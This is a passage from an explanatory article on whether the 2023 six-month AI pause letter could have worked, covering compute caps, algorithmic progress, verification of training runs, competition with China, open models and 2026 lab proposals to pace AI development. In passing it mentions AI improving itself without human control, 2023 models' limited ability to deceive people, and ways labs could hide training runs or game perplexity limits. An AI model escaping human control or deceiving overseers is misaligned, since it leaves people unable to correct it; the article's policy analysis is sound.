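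The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, so their complaint differs from Kilcher's. It is more relevant to the pause letter, which first asked the labs to agree to stop and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs failed to do so. Under the subscribers' theory, an agreement among the labs could be illegal, but asking governments for a moratorium would be acceptable.

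The suit is not evidence of a hidden motive, because it consists of allegations and the main conduct it describes took place in public. Its supporters can also believe the danger is real. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies controlled its safety. Trump, who opposed regulation, thought, unlike Kilcher, that it would hurt the companies. He asked why their leaders wanted rules that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented.

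The effect of such a slowdown would depend on who took part. If only the four companies slowed, their customers would wait longer for better models, but developers of open models could use the time to catch up. If governments extended the slowdown to everyone, those developers would lose that chance, and Kilcher's objection would apply again.

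## Could a six-month pause have worked?

No known source shows Kilcher arguing that a pause was unworkable, though others did. Andrew Ng doubted that a moratorium could work without government enforcement. According to Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the economist Tyler Cowen warned about losing to China and treated a temporary pause as if it would become permanent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the letter but expected the pause to do little. Labs would have gone on collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products on top of it, and after six months they could have trained the next model with better methods. He valued the pause as a precedent, because labs that had once stopped together would find it easier to trust each other when it mattered more. By his standard, the pause could have worked even if it barely slowed AI.

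### What counts as "more powerful than GPT-4"?

If the measure was training compute, as the Future of Life Institute later proposed, OpenAI would have had to reveal how much GPT-4 used or let someone else set a threshold.

A rough compute threshold would probably have been good enough for a six-month pause. Cottier estimated that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as its nearest rival, Minerva. With so few developers near the threshold, a small error in it would not have mattered much.

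Over several years compute becomes a much worse measure, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated this algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. At that rate a training run of fixed size is worth 6^*t* times as much after *t* years. Suppose a government had capped every run at 10^26 operations:

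| Time since the cap | Gain from better methods | Compute needed to match a run at the cap with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | 6 times | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 36 times | 3.6 × 10^27 |

A gain of 2.4 times is much smaller than the eightfold gap between GPT-4 and Minerva. A developer stuck at Minerva's scale would have needed about 14 months to close that gap through better methods alone. This assumes the sixfold rate already applied in 2023 and progress was smooth, which it may not have been. Still, a six-month halt would probably have ended before the threshold became badly outdated, while a cap lasting years would have allowed far stronger models than intended.

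In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A cap at that level would not have stopped those models. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more.

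Regulators can lower a threshold as methods improve. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, as 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But to hold capability constant, a cap would have to fall sixfold every year, from 10^26 to under 3 × 10^24 after two years. Each cut would extend the cap to developers with smaller budgets, and eventually to the makers of open models. A long pause enforced this way would therefore be open to Kilcher's complaint about licensing, even if it restricted only OpenAI at first.

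### How would anyone have checked?

The letter left this open, but Mowshowitz thought the signatories had at least chosen the right activity to restrict. Training a very large model is slow, expensive and requires specialised equipment, so it is harder to hide than anything people do with the model afterwards. But the institute's controls on access to computing power were still only a recommendation. If the labs had agreed to stop in April 2023, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on the companies' word and on employees willing to expose cheating. Evidence that a data centre was busy would not have shown that a company was training a model, because it could use the same chips to serve its customers.

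A more recent proposal shows how much detail a proper check might need. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log the chip-hours and purpose of each computing job and publish the totals. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but argue, based on their design rather than a trial, that extra audits could limit the error to about 6%.

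A complete halt to the largest runs should be easier to check than a slowdown of this kind, since an inspector would only have to find one forbidden run. But checking gets harder as the forbidden runs get smaller. backslashN drew this conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and thought it looked like "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

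### Would competitors and other countries have stopped?

Each lab had reason to keep going whatever the others did, even if they all would have preferred a general halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the labs. The letter's solution was a government moratorium if the labs would not agree to pause.

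Mowshowitz also thought people exaggerated how much a pause would hurt the leader. He thought OpenAI would not have lost its lead after six months without a new training run, because it could improve everything else in the meantime. He conceded that long-term government enforcement could be dystopian and lock in the current winners, but said this did not count against the first six months, which would be voluntary. That reply fails if any lab refuses to pause, because the letter then calls for government enforcement, and Ng's objection applies.

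China was the hardest case, because neither the labs nor the US government could order Chinese developers to stop. People were still making this argument in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Whether this objection applies to a 2023 pause depends on how far behind Chinese developers were. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-4's closest rival was an American model trained with an eighth as much compute. A Chinese lab that ignored the pause would have had a lot of catching up to do in six months. If the pause had lasted several years, the lab could have caught up, and the American government would have had to end the pause or accept that it had lost the lead.

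### Open models were already spreading

No pause could have recalled the leaked copies of LLaMA, and Mowshowitz had almost no hope of controlling what people built with them.

But the signatories only wanted to stop the next, stronger generation of models. Volunteers who fine-tuned existing ones, as OpenAssistant did, could have carried on. Open developers could even have trained a model as good as GPT-4 without breaking the terms. OpenAI would have lost customers, but the new model would have been no more powerful than what the public could already use through ChatGPT.

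A pause would become harder to maintain as methods improved, because more and more people could afford to train something stronger than GPT-4. If one of them released the weights, reimposing the limit would be impossible. A long pause would therefore have to restrict open developers, though a short one could leave them out.

### No lab paused

By September 2023, the six months had passed and none of the leading labs had paused. That month Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that companies were locked in a race to the bottom.

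Ng was therefore right that the labs would not stop unless forced to. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause, but no government passed one, appointed inspectors or set a penalty. So we know that a voluntary request failed, but very little about what an enforced pause would have done.

The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 is some evidence that a government can stop a company quickly. But the order was about who could use finished models and applied to one American company, so it is weak evidence of whether officials could detect secret training or stop a lab in another country.

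Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for thinking a pause would have failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

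Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since his company did not pause. His argument is still a serious one about technical safety research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter, because developing auditors, ways of tracking compute and agreements between labs does not require a dangerous model to practise on. By July 2026 Amodei had signed a statement that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down. People could have begun building some of those tools in 2023, as Mowshowitz more or less argued.

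### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute changed its request from a six-month pause to a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

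The new statement replaces the six-month deadline with conditions, which addresses Altman's 2023 question about what anyone would do when the six months ran out. It also does not restrict existing kinds of AI. But compliance would be harder to measure. People could test other models against GPT-4 because it already existed, while nobody can say in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. A regulator would need an earlier warning sign, and would again have to argue over thresholds.

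### What the leading labs proposed in 2026

The heads of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter, but three years later some of them were asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. According to Axios, it was the first leading lab to do so. Anthropic said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code and that AI might be getting close to building its own successors.

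On 28 July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

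The employees asked for much less than the pause letter did, because they asked only for the ability to slow down and not for anyone to use it yet. They accepted the old objection about competition, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, repeated his 2023 argument that it would be too late to cooperate if nobody had laid the groundwork.

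Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei admitted that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support, and the antitrust suit followed within days.

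Dave Karpf (2026) objected to who was in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was currently winning it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The pause letter's signatories had raised much the same objection about "unelected tech leaders".

The labs also had to decide what to measure, which the letter had left open. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He wanted them to agree on a level they would not go below until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would account for better pretraining methods, because it measures the result of training rather than the resources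 used.

A limit on perplexity has its own loopholes. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and developers can improve the model a great deal afterwards by rewarding it for good answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces, which lowers their perplexity per piece without making them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought developers could game the measure but judged that a limit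 would be better than nothing.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks is about a quarter of the time the pause letter had asked for, and only one company was pausing.

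In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.
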